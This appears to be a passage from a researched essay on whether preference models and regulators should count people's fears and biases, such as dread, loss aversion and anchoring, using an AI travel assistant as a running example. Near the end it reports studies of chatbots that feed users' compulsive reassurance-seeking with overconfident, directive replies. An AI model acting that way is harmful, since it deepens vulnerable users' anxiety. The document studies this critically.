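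The justices said they didn't mean to belittle the residents' fears, and their test would also let an agency ignore distress about a large and well-documented risk, so they did not hold that groundless fears are unimportant. Dougherty (1983), a lawyer who reviewed the decision, thought the result hard to fault but found that the opinion left several questions unresolved. For a preference model, the length of the causal chain hardly matters, since two hours of terror are just as bad whether they come from imagining a crash or from turbulence. The worry about cost applies more widely, although the FDA priced the nurse's anxiety with one percentage and one multiplication.

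Zeckhauser and Sunstein use the same accident to show how following a fear's verdict can do harm. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer. But Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the public's reaction for halting the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years, during which coal and oil plants surely caused many more health problems through air pollution. Orders for reactors had already fallen sharply before 1979, so fear was probably not the only cause. Still, the example shows that a policy based on the verdict may do more harm than the distress it relieves.

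### How much of the price is distress?

An agency that wants to count only the distress has to separate it from the fear's verdict, but people's willingness to pay usually reflects both. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people to imagine facing either a 20-dollar penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The typical participant would pay 1 dollar to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and 18 dollars to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of the shock, the figures were 7 dollars and 10 dollars.

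If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth 10 dollars, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but participants said they would pay 7 dollars. The extra 6.90 dollars might buy relief from dreading the shock in a laboratory, in which case an agency should count it as distress. Or people may have pictured the shock and ignored how unlikely it was, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein call probability neglect. That neglect would be part of the fear's verdict. The payments fit either explanation, and because the participants were only imagining the experiment, nobody could observe how much dread they would have felt.

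People's answers about real drinking water raise similar doubts. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* reports a survey on the chemical bisphenol A in plastic bottles, residues of the weedkiller atrazine, and traces of prescription drugs. Even people who were unsure whether they were exposed said they would pay inordinate sums to reduce the risk, so their answers may not reliably measure the benefits of reducing it. Being unsure may itself be worrying, but a survey that measures only willingness to pay can't show how much of the sum comes from worry.

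Mixing the two can also lead to double counting. If the director of Happyville took the full 1,000 dollars and then added 100 for anxiety, she would count each resident's worry twice. Adler's method avoids this only if the agency's price for the physical harm does not already include dread of it. The agency must also not count both the worry a resident would feel if she drank from the tap and the cost of the bottled water she buys to avoid it.

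Economists disagree about whether to use mistaken valuations. Robinson and Hammitt (2011), in *Behavioral Economics and Regulatory Analysis*, observed that researchers had paid more attention to how irrational behaviour affects a policy's design than to how it affects the valuation of the policy's results. *Rational benefit assessment for an irrational world* proposes assessing benefits as if people were fully informed and acted rationally in their own interest. It would have governments treat underestimated and overestimated dangers consistently, by discouraging products whose dangers people underestimate and helping people form accurate beliefs about dangers they overestimate. On this approach, passengers' exaggerated beliefs about the danger of flying are no reason to tighten aeroplane safety rules. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* defends the older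 principle that people's free choices are the only way to know their preferences.

Neither approach handles Happyville well. By the first standard, the plant is worthless because fully informed and rational residents wouldn't be afraid, even though the actual residents have heard the facts many times and still worry. By the second, it is worth the whole million dollars, including the 300 dollars that each resident would pay to escape a risk that doesn't exist. Counting the distress separately seems better than either, if someone can measure it.

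### Rewarding fear, and cheaper ways to relieve it

If agencies act on fear, people who oppose a project have a reason to show as much of it as they can. The Supreme Court justices noted that anyone who dislikes a project may suffer anxiety and a sense of helplessness. An agency could make exaggeration harder, though not impossible, by surveying randomly chosen residents instead of relying on whoever comes to a hearing. There is also evidence from families and clinics that giving way to a fear can strengthen it.

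A worse problem arises when people fear each other. The justices mentioned past lawsuits in which neighbours had opposed a jail, a job-training centre and low-income housing. Some such neighbours are terrified of newcomers who will never harm them. If distress counts however unreasonable it is, theirs counts too, and the most prejudiced neighbourhood has the strongest case for keeping others out. An agency could record the distress and still hold that the newcomers' claim to a home outweighs it, but that would require a principle of fairness that Adler's calculation doesn't contain. A model of one person's preferences largely avoids the problem, because the traveller who fears flying also bears most of the burden of avoiding it. With environmental risks, Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out, the people who demand protection are often not the ones who pay for it.

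Even an agency that counts fear in full should look for the cheapest way to relieve it. In the example, fear costs each Happyville resident 700 dollars a year in bottled water and worry, so a plant that costs 650 dollars per resident leaves a gain of 50. Suppose the residents could instead appoint a laboratory of their own choice, for 50 dollars per resident. The laboratory would be better than the plant if it reassured more than one resident in seven. Portney stipulated that the director's explanations had failed, but frightened people may believe a laboratory they chose themselves.

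A fake plant might be cheaper still. Since the substance is harmless, a building that only sounded like a treatment plant would relieve the residents as much as a real one, as long as they believed in it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein give a more defensible example of reassurance: the sound of mounted police at night calms people, although patrol cars may be better at catching criminals. But mounted police involve no deception, while officials would have to lie about the fake plant for years. If the residents found out, they would have good reason to trust the officials even less. A director who cared only about distress could object to the lie only because the residents might find out.

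### Twelve flights and the days before them

On this view, the traveller's assistant should give no weight to her feeling that aeroplanes are dangerous. It shouldn't spend extra money to put her on the slightly safer of two very safe airlines. But it should count the distress that flying causes her, and might pay for an aisle seat or a friend's ticket if either would reduce it.

Her train tickets don't show how much distress the job's twelve flights would cause, because the 580 euros she gives up to avoid each flight may partly reflect the fear's verdict. The same may be true of the 7 dollars for avoiding an unlikely shock. The assistant could try Adler's method instead. Twelve two-hour flights add up to one full day. If terror destroyed the whole value of that day, the loss would be 1,022 dollars at the FDA's price, or about the same number of euros if the two currencies are roughly equal.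 That is far less than the 5,000 euros she would gain, so the assistant should advise her to take the job.

This estimate is probably too low. Terror may be worse than losing the hours altogether, since frightened passengers might gladly spend the flight unconscious. She may also dread each flight before she boards. If dread made each of the ten days before a flight 3% worse, it would add about 3,700 euros a year to the estimate, and she should still accept. At 4% it would add about 4,900, and she should decline. To advise her, the assistant needs to know how she sleeps and how often she thinks about the flight in the week before it. It could ask her the next time she has to fly.

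If she never flies, she may feel hardly any terror. Her train tickets then resemble the bottled water in Happyville, because she loses the 400 euros and nine hours to her fear even if she spends the journey reading happily. The assistant should therefore recommend the pill whether or not she wants the job, after checking that it removes the terror and not only the freezing at the gate.

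## Biases that may express a value: certainty, loss and dread

The traveller would gladly lose her fear, but many people endorse their biases. A man who refuses a favourable bet on a coin toss may say that he hates losing money, and he could be describing something he values.

Three tests can help an adviser judge such a defence. In the revision test, someone shows the person that their choices conflict and sees which ones they change. In the removal test, an experimenter takes away the thing the person supposedly values and checks whether the pattern disappears too. In the reasons test, the modeller considers what reason the person would give and checks whether their choices vary with it. Researchers have used versions of these tests on the taste for certainty, loss aversion and dread of certain kinds of disaster.

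### Certainty and the Allais choices

In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais put two imaginary choices to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) gives the sums in dollars. In the first choice, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 offers a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, Gamble 3 offers an 11% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4 offers a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do.

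Savage was at the conference to present expected utility theory, which forbids that combination. According to the theory, a rational person gives each outcome a value u, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the gamble with the highest total. If nothing is worth 0, choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means that

u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2.5 million) + 0.89 × u(500,000),

and therefore that 0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2.5 million). Choosing Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 means exactly the reverse, so no set of values fits both choices.

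Savage later imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2.5 million | 500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 2.5 million | 0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage picks, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter. For those tickets, both pairs offer the same choice. Savage switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

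Dietrich and colleagues think Savage reasoned well, but deny that his example allows economists to correct other people. A conflict between two choices doesn't show which is wrong, and Savage could have restored consistency by switching to Gamble 2 instead. He also started from a principle that seemed right to him. Someone who looks at the same table and finds the principle unconvincing hasn't made an error by their own standards.

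Such a person could have a reason. If she takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1, she will know that she gave up a certain fortune, whereas with Gamble 4 she expected to win nothing anyway. Let r be how much worse it is to win nothing after turning down a sure 500,000. Her choice of Gamble 1 now requires only that

0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2.5 million) − 0.01 × r,

which is compatible with choosing Gamble 4 if r is large enough. The danger is that a little redescription can rescue almost any inconsistency. The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*: treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This is sensible, but the modeller then needs a view about which regrets are rational.

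### Do people revise their choices?

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices. Those who had followed Savage's principle then read an argument for Allais's pattern, and those who had chosen Allais's pattern read one for Savage's principle. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 chose Allais's pattern. A second group rated both arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument more highly, but then mostly followed Savage's principle. The experiment was small and used imaginary money. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent experiments, run to modern standards, support the original result that people often keep their choices after reading the opposing argument.

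In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) obtained results more favourable to Savage. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, saw six sensible rules of consistent choice and six opposite rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. About 85% accepted a typical sensible rule and about 10% a typical opposite one. The participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations of the sensible rules. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule she had accepted, she saw the rule and the choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could affect her pay.

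Across the six sensible rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of violations and dropped the rule in 13%. The results were less clear for independence, the rule that Allais's choices break. It requires someone who prefers A to B to also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, if the two gambles are otherwise identical. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested this rule and its opposite online with 500 people.

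| What participants did about a violation | Independence, laboratory | Its opposite, laboratory | Independence, online | Its opposite, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the conflict alone | 47% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Dropped the rule | 16% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 34% | 24% | 31% | 31% |
| Did something else | 3% | 10% | 5% | 6% |

The online participants were as ready to change their choices to fit the absurd rule as to fit the sensible one. Some of them were probably inattentive, or happy to go along with any rule they were shown. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the independence rule (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did both about equally often. So a revision isn't always a sign that someone has thought harder.

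Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. They found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. One is transivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The other requires that a person's choice between two options not depend on whether a third is available. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second rule. They found no such evidence for independence. They suggest that some rules are too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, leaving the conflict alone doesn't amount to defending the violation.

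Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better than they were. They left out the absurd rules, let everyone revise, and used lotteries in which a person might have a reason to break a rule. One lottery gave a 20% chance of 30 euros, a 42% chance of 9 euros and otherwise nothing. The other was the same except that the chance of 9 euros was only 38%. A single draw decided both lotteries, and on a fifth of the draws the first paid nothing while the second paid 30 euros. Someone who would hate to find out they had missed the 30 euros might sensibly take the second lottery despite its worse odds.

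The study classified a violation as a mistake if the participant later changed her choices and accepted the rule, and as intentional if she kept her choices and rejected the rule. About 70% of the classifiable violations were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule except the one that forbids choosing a plainly worse lottery. The study did not include independence itself, but the results suggest that the proportion of mistakes depends heavily on whether the experimenter makes the reasons for breaking a rule easy to see.

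An assistant therefore can't look up whether the taste for certainty is a mistake. It could show its client the table of tickets and the argument from regret, then ask whether she wants to change anything. She could do this in ten minutes, and it asks much less of her than Brandt's repeated confrontation with all the relevant facts.

### Loss aversion without losses

The removal test is useful for people who can't explain their choices. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, researchers have found many times that people pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Both patterns reverse when the gain or loss is likely: people value a gamble for gains below its average payout, and would rather gamble than accept a sure loss of the same average size. In prospect theory, published in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky explain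 these patterns by assuming that people give small probabilities too much weight and feel losses more strongly than gains. Economists have often treated both tendencies as tastes.

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the patterns appear even without risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one lottery, 90 boxes held 25 dollars each and 10 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid out its contents. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter paid the average of all 100 boxes, so the participant received 22.50 dollars for certain. Because the mirror involves no risk, risk preferences give no one a reason to value it at anything other than 22.50 dollars.

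Participants nevertheless undervalued and overvalued the mirrors in much the same pattern as the lotteries. They also showed loss aversion with mirrors. In one task, half the boxes held a loss of 10 dollars and the other half held a gain that rose from one row of the screen to the next. When the gain was 18 dollars, the mirror paid (18 − 10) / 2 = 4 dollars with certainty, so a participant who chose zero instead gave up 4 dollars without avoiding any loss. People who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payment. Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value. He argued that they are weak evidence of people's tastes for risk or loss, and that policymakers shouldn't accommodate them.

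Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* that most participants had not understood the mirrors. Three quarters had got at least one comprehension question wrong, and this group chose options that were worse in every respect 5 to 10 times as often as people in previous studies. Among those who had made no errors, the median participant valued the mirrors about correctly but still showed the usual patterns with lotteries.

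In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) pointed out that the questions were there to teach people the rules, and that participants made far fewer errors as they went along. He also objected to the use of the median. Even participants who made no errors in the questions gave the mirrors an average value that was wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries. About three quarters of their individual errors were in that direction, and people's errors with mirrors still predicted their choices with lotteries.

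Both sides may be right about different people. Some careful participants seem to misjudge the value of anything made of many parts. Others value the mirrors correctly and change their behaviour only when there is real risk, which complexity alone doesn't easily explain. An assistant could find out which kind of person it is dealing with by offering a mirror of the coin toss, with 50 boxes showing a gain of 110 euros and 50 showing a loss of 100, that pays the average of 5 euros for certain. If the man who refuses the toss also refuses the 5 euros, he has probably misunderstood or given up on the arithmetic, and his refusals are poor evidence that he hates losing. If he takes the 5 euros and still refuses the toss, his reluctance depends on the risk of loss, and the assistant has some reason to keep it in the model.

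The reason isn't conclusive, though, because he may dismiss his own reluctance as timidity. The removal test can show that a pattern isn't about what the person says it is about, but it can't show that the person endorses it. The same man could also fail with the boxes because of poor arithmetic and still sincerely hate losing. And an experiment with 10 or 15 dollars may reveal little about how he would feel about losing his house.

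### What the verdict changes: retiring later

In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (2023), Daniel Reck and Arthur Seibold studied how governments should treat loss aversion. They looked at retirement in Germany, where more people stop work at exactly the official age than the money at stake would explain. The official age seems to act as a reference point, the level from which people count gains and losses. Someone who planned to stop at 65 may experience work at 65 and a half as a loss.

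Suppose a worker would gain 3,000 euros from one more year of work, after allowing for the effort, but would feel a loss of 4,000 because the year falls after the official retirement age of 65. So she retires at 65. A government could get her to work until 66 either by paying her a bonus of 1,500 euros or by raising the official age to 66, which would also move her reference point. The table compares her gain with the cost of the bonus and ignores taxes and pension payments.

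| Policy | Net gain if the felt loss counts | Net gain if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1,500 euros | 3,000 + 1,500 − 4,000 − 1,500 = −1,000 | 3,000 + 1,500 − 1,500 = +3,000 |
| Official age of 66 | +3,000 | +3,000 |

If the felt loss counts, the bonus pays her to do something she dislikes and the money is wasted. If the feeling is a mistake, the bonus gets her to do what is good for her. Raising the official age helps her either way, because it removes the loss. Reck and Seibold similarly found in the German data that raising the official age appeared to improve welfare, while paying people to retire later had an ambiguous effect. The invented worker is healthy enough to keep working, but a higher official age could seriously harm someone who isn't.

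### Dread and probability neglect

Paul Slovic, the psychologist who had tested Allais's choices with Tversky, later spent much of his career studying why the public and experts rank dangers differently. His 1987 paper *Perception of Risk* reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. In earlier work by Slovic and his colleagues, the same lay groups had estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but they were worried about a disastrous year.

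Slovic found that the public's ratings of risk depended strongly on what he called dread, which combines a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely. He thought the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and reflected legitimate concerns. Many people would readily say that a danger is worse when it is forced on them, or that it is worse for a hundred neighbours to die together than for a hundred strangers to die in separate accidents, and they can say so without being wrong about any fact, unlike the residents of Happyville.

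In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein blamed strong emotion for people's disregard of the odds. Some people would pay nearly as much to avoid an unlikely electric shock as to avoid an almost certain one, but few of them would defend this by saying they don't care about the odds.

Slovic and Sunstein could both be right, and a modeller can sometimes separate the two effects by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a woman would pay 5 euros to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the road and 15 euros to avoid the same risk in an aeroplane. She may mind the second death three times as much. If so, she should pay about 50 and 150 euros to avoid risks ten times as large. If she still offers 15 euros to avoid the larger aeroplane risk, she is neglecting probability. If she says she minds the lack of control, the extra she pays for the aeroplane risk should shrink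 when she has more control and the odds stay the same.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. In 2004, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this had caused 353 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of people killed aboard the four hijacked aeroplanes. In 2006, he put the figure for the first twelve months at about 1,500. Other researchers have since revised both the number and the explanation:

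- Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) allowed for weather, road conditions and existing trends. They estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all.
- Su and colleagues (2009) found the increase mainly in the north-east of the country, and suggested that people near the attacks were driving worse because of stress, and more often after drinking or taking drugs.
- Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) found that driving had increased most near New York and in states with plenty of highways, and that deaths had risen more where driving had.

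Estimates of the extra road deaths in late 2001 differ by a factor of almost three, and some of those deaths may have had nothing to do with avoiding aeroplanes. But several hundred people probably did die because they or someone else chose to drive instead of fly.

Most people who drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks probably made a mistake if their reason was to stay alive. Nobody knew in October 2001 whether more attacks would follow, so a driver might say she was being cautious. But the transport researchers Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that flying would have become as dangerous as driving only if attacks on that scale had happened about once a month. If a driver expected that, her choice made sense given her forecast, even though the forecast was wrong. A driver who preferred a larger risk of dying on the road to a smaller risk of being killed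 by a hijacker also had a reason, and nobody could use figures to refute it. We can't tell from the road statistics how many drivers had each reason.

### Anchoring, which almost nobody defends

In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec published an experiment in which 55 business students were shown six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis reported much weaker effects in similar experiments, so the original effect may be unusually large.

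Anchoring fails all three tests. Anyone who learned that the digits had raised their offer would be unlikely to defend it. The digits carry no information about the keyboard, so the experiment's design ruled out any possible value. And having a number that ends in 88 isn't a reason to pay more for anything.

But a modeller who rejects the anchor still doesn't know what the keyboard is worth to the student. An offer made without the digits might depend on some other number, such as the last price the student saw in a shop. The students' rankings were more stable, since nearly all of them offered more for the better of two wines whatever their digits were. The modeller could keep the rankings and treat the prices as very rough.

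### How a phobia differs

If the traveller's assistant showed her thirty years of train tickets alongside her statements that flying is safe and that she wants to see more of her sister, she would readily agree that they conflict, and would know at once which she wanted to change. But she may well buy another train ticket next year, because she can't drop her terror the way Savage could switch to a different gamble once he saw the conflict in his choices.

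By Nielsen and Rehbeck's measure, she would be among the participants who kept a rule and went on breaking it, which happened in 37% of violations. They attribute this partly to effort, and found some signs that participants left more conflicts unresolved as they tired. For someone with a phobia, the modeller has to separate what she would change if she could from what she does next, which the experiment combines. Loss aversion seldom creates that gap over a small bet, because a man who decides that his refusal was timid can usually accept the next bet.

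She also doesn't need an experimenter to remove the danger, because she already believes it is negligible. The nearest equivalent to one of Oprea's mirrors would be an aeroplane parked in a hangar with its doors open. If she panicked there too, she wouldn't be responding to the risk of a crash, though she might be afraid of the cabin itself. If she would still accept an offer to sleep through the flight, her avoidance would pass the removal test as a response to distress but not as a response to danger. The same distinction might apply to loss aversion, if a man knows that losing 100 euros wouldn't matter to him but still can't sleep after losing it.

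She also doesn't defend her fear of flying, whereas the people Slovic studied would defend their dread of a nuclear accident. If her assistant pressed her, she might say that she hates not being in control. An American who drove instead of flying in October 2001 could give that reason, but she takes the train, which she doesn't control either.

Even a sincere dread of air crashes would explain very little of what she gives up to avoid flying. Suppose that she, like the woman in the example, would pay 5 euros to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the road and 15 euros to avoid the same risk in the air. If her flight carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death, avoiding that risk is worth 1.50 euros to her. But she spends 580 euros in money and time to avoid one flight. For dread to account for all of that, she would have to mind dying in an air crash more than a thousand times as much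 as dying on the road.

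## What happens when others give way to a fear or override it

When the assistant books the traveller a train instead of a flight, it spares her two hours of terror but also takes away a chance to find out how she would cope. A clerk who sells her one ticket hardly affects her fear, but an assistant that arranges all her travel for ten years may help to keep the fear going. It would then be recording a preference it had partly created. Booking her onto flights against her wishes would be the opposite error. Most of the evidence about giving way to fears comes from the families of anxious children and of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), though researchers have recently begun to study chatbots.

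### How relief keeps a fear going

People often start accommodating someone's fear out of kindness. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) describes parents who sleep beside a child with separation anxiety, and parents who speak for a child with social phobia or stop having guests.

Suppose a boy dreads talking to waiters, so his father orders for him. The boy's dread ends at once, and he learns that staying silent works. His father learns that ordering for him is a quick way to avoid a scene. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means that people repeat a behaviour because it removes something unpleasant. *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* explains accommodation, such as the father's ordering, in this way. According to the standard theory, as described in *Bidirectional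 Relationship Between Family Accommodation and Youth Anxiety During Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment* (Bertelsen, Himle and Håland, 2022), accommodation also prevents the boy's fear from weakening through exposure and keeps him from discovering that he could have managed by himself.

Reassurance can have the same effect. A man who worries about a headache feels better when his wife tells him it is nothing, but the doubt returns. He may also conclude that he got through the evening because she reassured him, not because he could cope. Over time, reassurance tends to work less well and he needs more of it.

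People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, distressing thoughts and repeat certain acts to relieve the distress. A woman who fears that she has run someone over might drive back to check, or repeatedly ask her husband to tell her that she hasn't. In *Pooled frequency meta-analysis of family-accommodation (FA) in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)*, Pellegrini, Tardivo and colleagues (2025) combined 39 studies of 2,750 patients and 3,666 carers and estimated that relatives accommodate the disorder at least once a week in 93% of cases and every day in 48%. Reassurance was the most common form. About 42% of carers feared, at least weekly, what would happen if they refused. Some young patients do become aggressive when relatives refuse.

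### Does giving way make a fear worse?

Families accommodate more when a relative's OCD is more severe. A 2024 review of 108 studies and 8,928 patients, which Pellegrini and colleagues summarise, found a correlation of 0.42 between accommodation and severity. This correlation could arise because accommodation makes OCD worse or because relatives give way more to someone who is suffering more.

Two other results from the same review favour the second explanation. The amount of accommodation before treatment didn't predict how well patients did. Treatments that left the family out still reduced accommodation a great deal, as did medication alone in one study. Pellegrini and colleagues suggest that accommodation may be a by-product of OCD and a natural response to it, and worry that treating it as a cause leads clinicians to blame families. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that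 accommodation is harmless. Even if effective treatment can overcome its influence, accommodation could affect a person who never gets treatment for decades.

Bertelsen and colleagues tested whether parents' accommodation leads to young people's anxiety or the other way round. They followed 73 Norwegians aged 12 to 18 through ten sessions of group cognitive behavioural therapy. At each session, parents rated their own accommodation and the young people rated their own anxiety. When accommodation rose by one standard deviation, anxiety at the next session was 0.11 standard deviations higher. The effect of anxiety on later accommodation was about twice as large, at 0.23. The researchers had expected accommodation to have the stronger effect.

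So each seems to reinforce the other, but the study can't establish that either causes the other. The therapy targeted both, and both scores fell over the ten sessions, so some of the link may only reflect that shared decline. Most participants had social anxiety, and a specific phobia was the main diagnosis for only two.

### A trial that treated only the parents

A better test is to change what parents do and see whether the child improves. Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to two treatments. For 64 of the children, only the parents saw a therapist. Their programme, called SPACE, taught them to identify and systematically reduce their accommodations, and to tell the child that they accepted the distress and were confident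 the child could bear it. The other 60 children had CBT themselves, and their parents had no treatment. Both treatments lasted twelve sessions, and 97 children completed all the sessions and assessments.

The trial tested whether SPACE was worse than CBT by more than a preset margin, and it wasn't. Assessors who didn't know which treatment a child had received found that about 60% of each group no longer had any anxiety disorder, according to Newswise. They judged that 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group had improved significantly, though chance could explain a gap of that size among so few children.

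The SPACE trial is the strongest evidence that other people's behaviour can affect a fear, because the therapists never met the children in the SPACE group. The trial had no untreated group, so some of those children might have recovered without help. But SPACE matched CBT, the best-established treatment for childhood anxiety, so it probably has some effect.

It is less clear that the children improved because their parents accommodated them less. Parents in the SPACE group also learned to express acceptance and confidence, which may matter as much. Accommodation fell in both groups and fell further with SPACE, yet the children's anxiety improved by similar amounts. The drop in the CBT group, whose parents received no treatment, also supports the view that parents give way less once a child is less afraid.

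If accommodation were the main thing keeping these children anxious, those whose parents accommodated most should have gained most from SPACE. Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2021), in *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment*, looked for such differences among 39 characteristics of the families. Their search did not select accommodation, whether rated by parents or children. By the parents' ratings, CBT worked better for children whose mothers showed little negativity towards them during a difficult puzzle. But with only 124 children, a search among 39 characteristics is unreliable and could easily have missed a real effect of accommodation.

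The parents in the SPACE group changed their own behaviour and left their children to decide how to respond, so they were not overriding them. A father who stops ordering for his son doesn't force him to speak to the waiter. Similarly, an assistant could stop reassuring the traveller about every weather forecast without booking her a flight. The comparison is limited, because parents may choose a seven-year-old's treatment, but the traveller is entitled to choose her own.

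### Chatbots and compulsive reassurance

A husband who has answered the same question nine times will eventually refuse or fall asleep. A chatbot can keep answering all night and discuss every detail of the question. Developers also build chatbots to do what users ask, and a person with OCD may be asking them to take part in a compulsion.

Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts that mentioned AI on a Reddit forum about OCD. In 35 of them, people described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that a teacher would wrongly accuse them of using it to cheat. In 31 they described using AI for compulsions, and 38 contained other discussion, including warnings to fellow sufferers. Some posts fell into more than one group. Barkhuff found three kinds of compulsion:

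- People sought reassurance, for instance about whether they might be pregnant. Several knew that this was a compulsion and asked the forum how to stop.
- Others confessed things to a chatbot in order to hear that what they had done was acceptable. One later panicked on realising that the conversations weren't private.
- A few handed over decisions. A 23-year-old had asked ChatGPT what to study and even what to do in old age, and explained that the alternative was to keep asking their parents.

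One person who had started sending their worries to ChatGPT instead of their friends wrote that the friends probably thought they were getting better. A preference model would wrongly indicate a recovery if built from the person's messages to friends, or a love of asking questions if built from the chatbot's records.

The chatbots didn't respond consistently. One poster reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance, while another said that AI had encouraged their compulsions. These are only two posts, and the posters may have used different models or asked very different things. Barkhuff took the posts that the forum's search ranked as most relevant, coded them all alone, and couldn't check anyone's diagnosis. The posts therefore show that people use chatbots in these ways, but not how many do or whether it makes them worse, and one poster insisted that reassurance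 from AI always ended their spirals.

Wang (2026) tested models more systematically in a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*. Wang turned 360 Reddit posts into prompts about subjects such as illness, careers and relationships, and gave each one to four models. Wang then used GPT-5.4 to judge which of eight behaviours each reply contained.

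| What the reply did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered too much certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Told the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Invited further discussion | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Treated the feared belief as justified | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
| Admitted what the model couldn't know | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
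| Helped the user reach their own judgement | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| Pointed out the search for reassurance | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
| Turned the user towards ways of coping | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

Many replies did several of these things at once. A 21-year-old who was terrified of motor neurone disease asked for reassurance that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 said it couldn't, suggested a single visit to a doctor, and explained that reassurance helps only briefly. It then offered to go through the symptoms with the user, which would have started the checking again.

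The judge counted the first part of that reply as too much certainty, although it is true that thinking about the disease doesn't cause it. Pretending to be unsure would have been less honest and might well have frightened the user more. So the figures in the table's first row probably include some replies that were correct. Three people had confirmed that GPT-5.4 could recognise posts that sought reassurance, but nobody checked its scoring of the replies, some of which it had written itself. Wang also collected only one reply to each prompt, whereas the harm, if there is any, would come from repeated replies to the same question.

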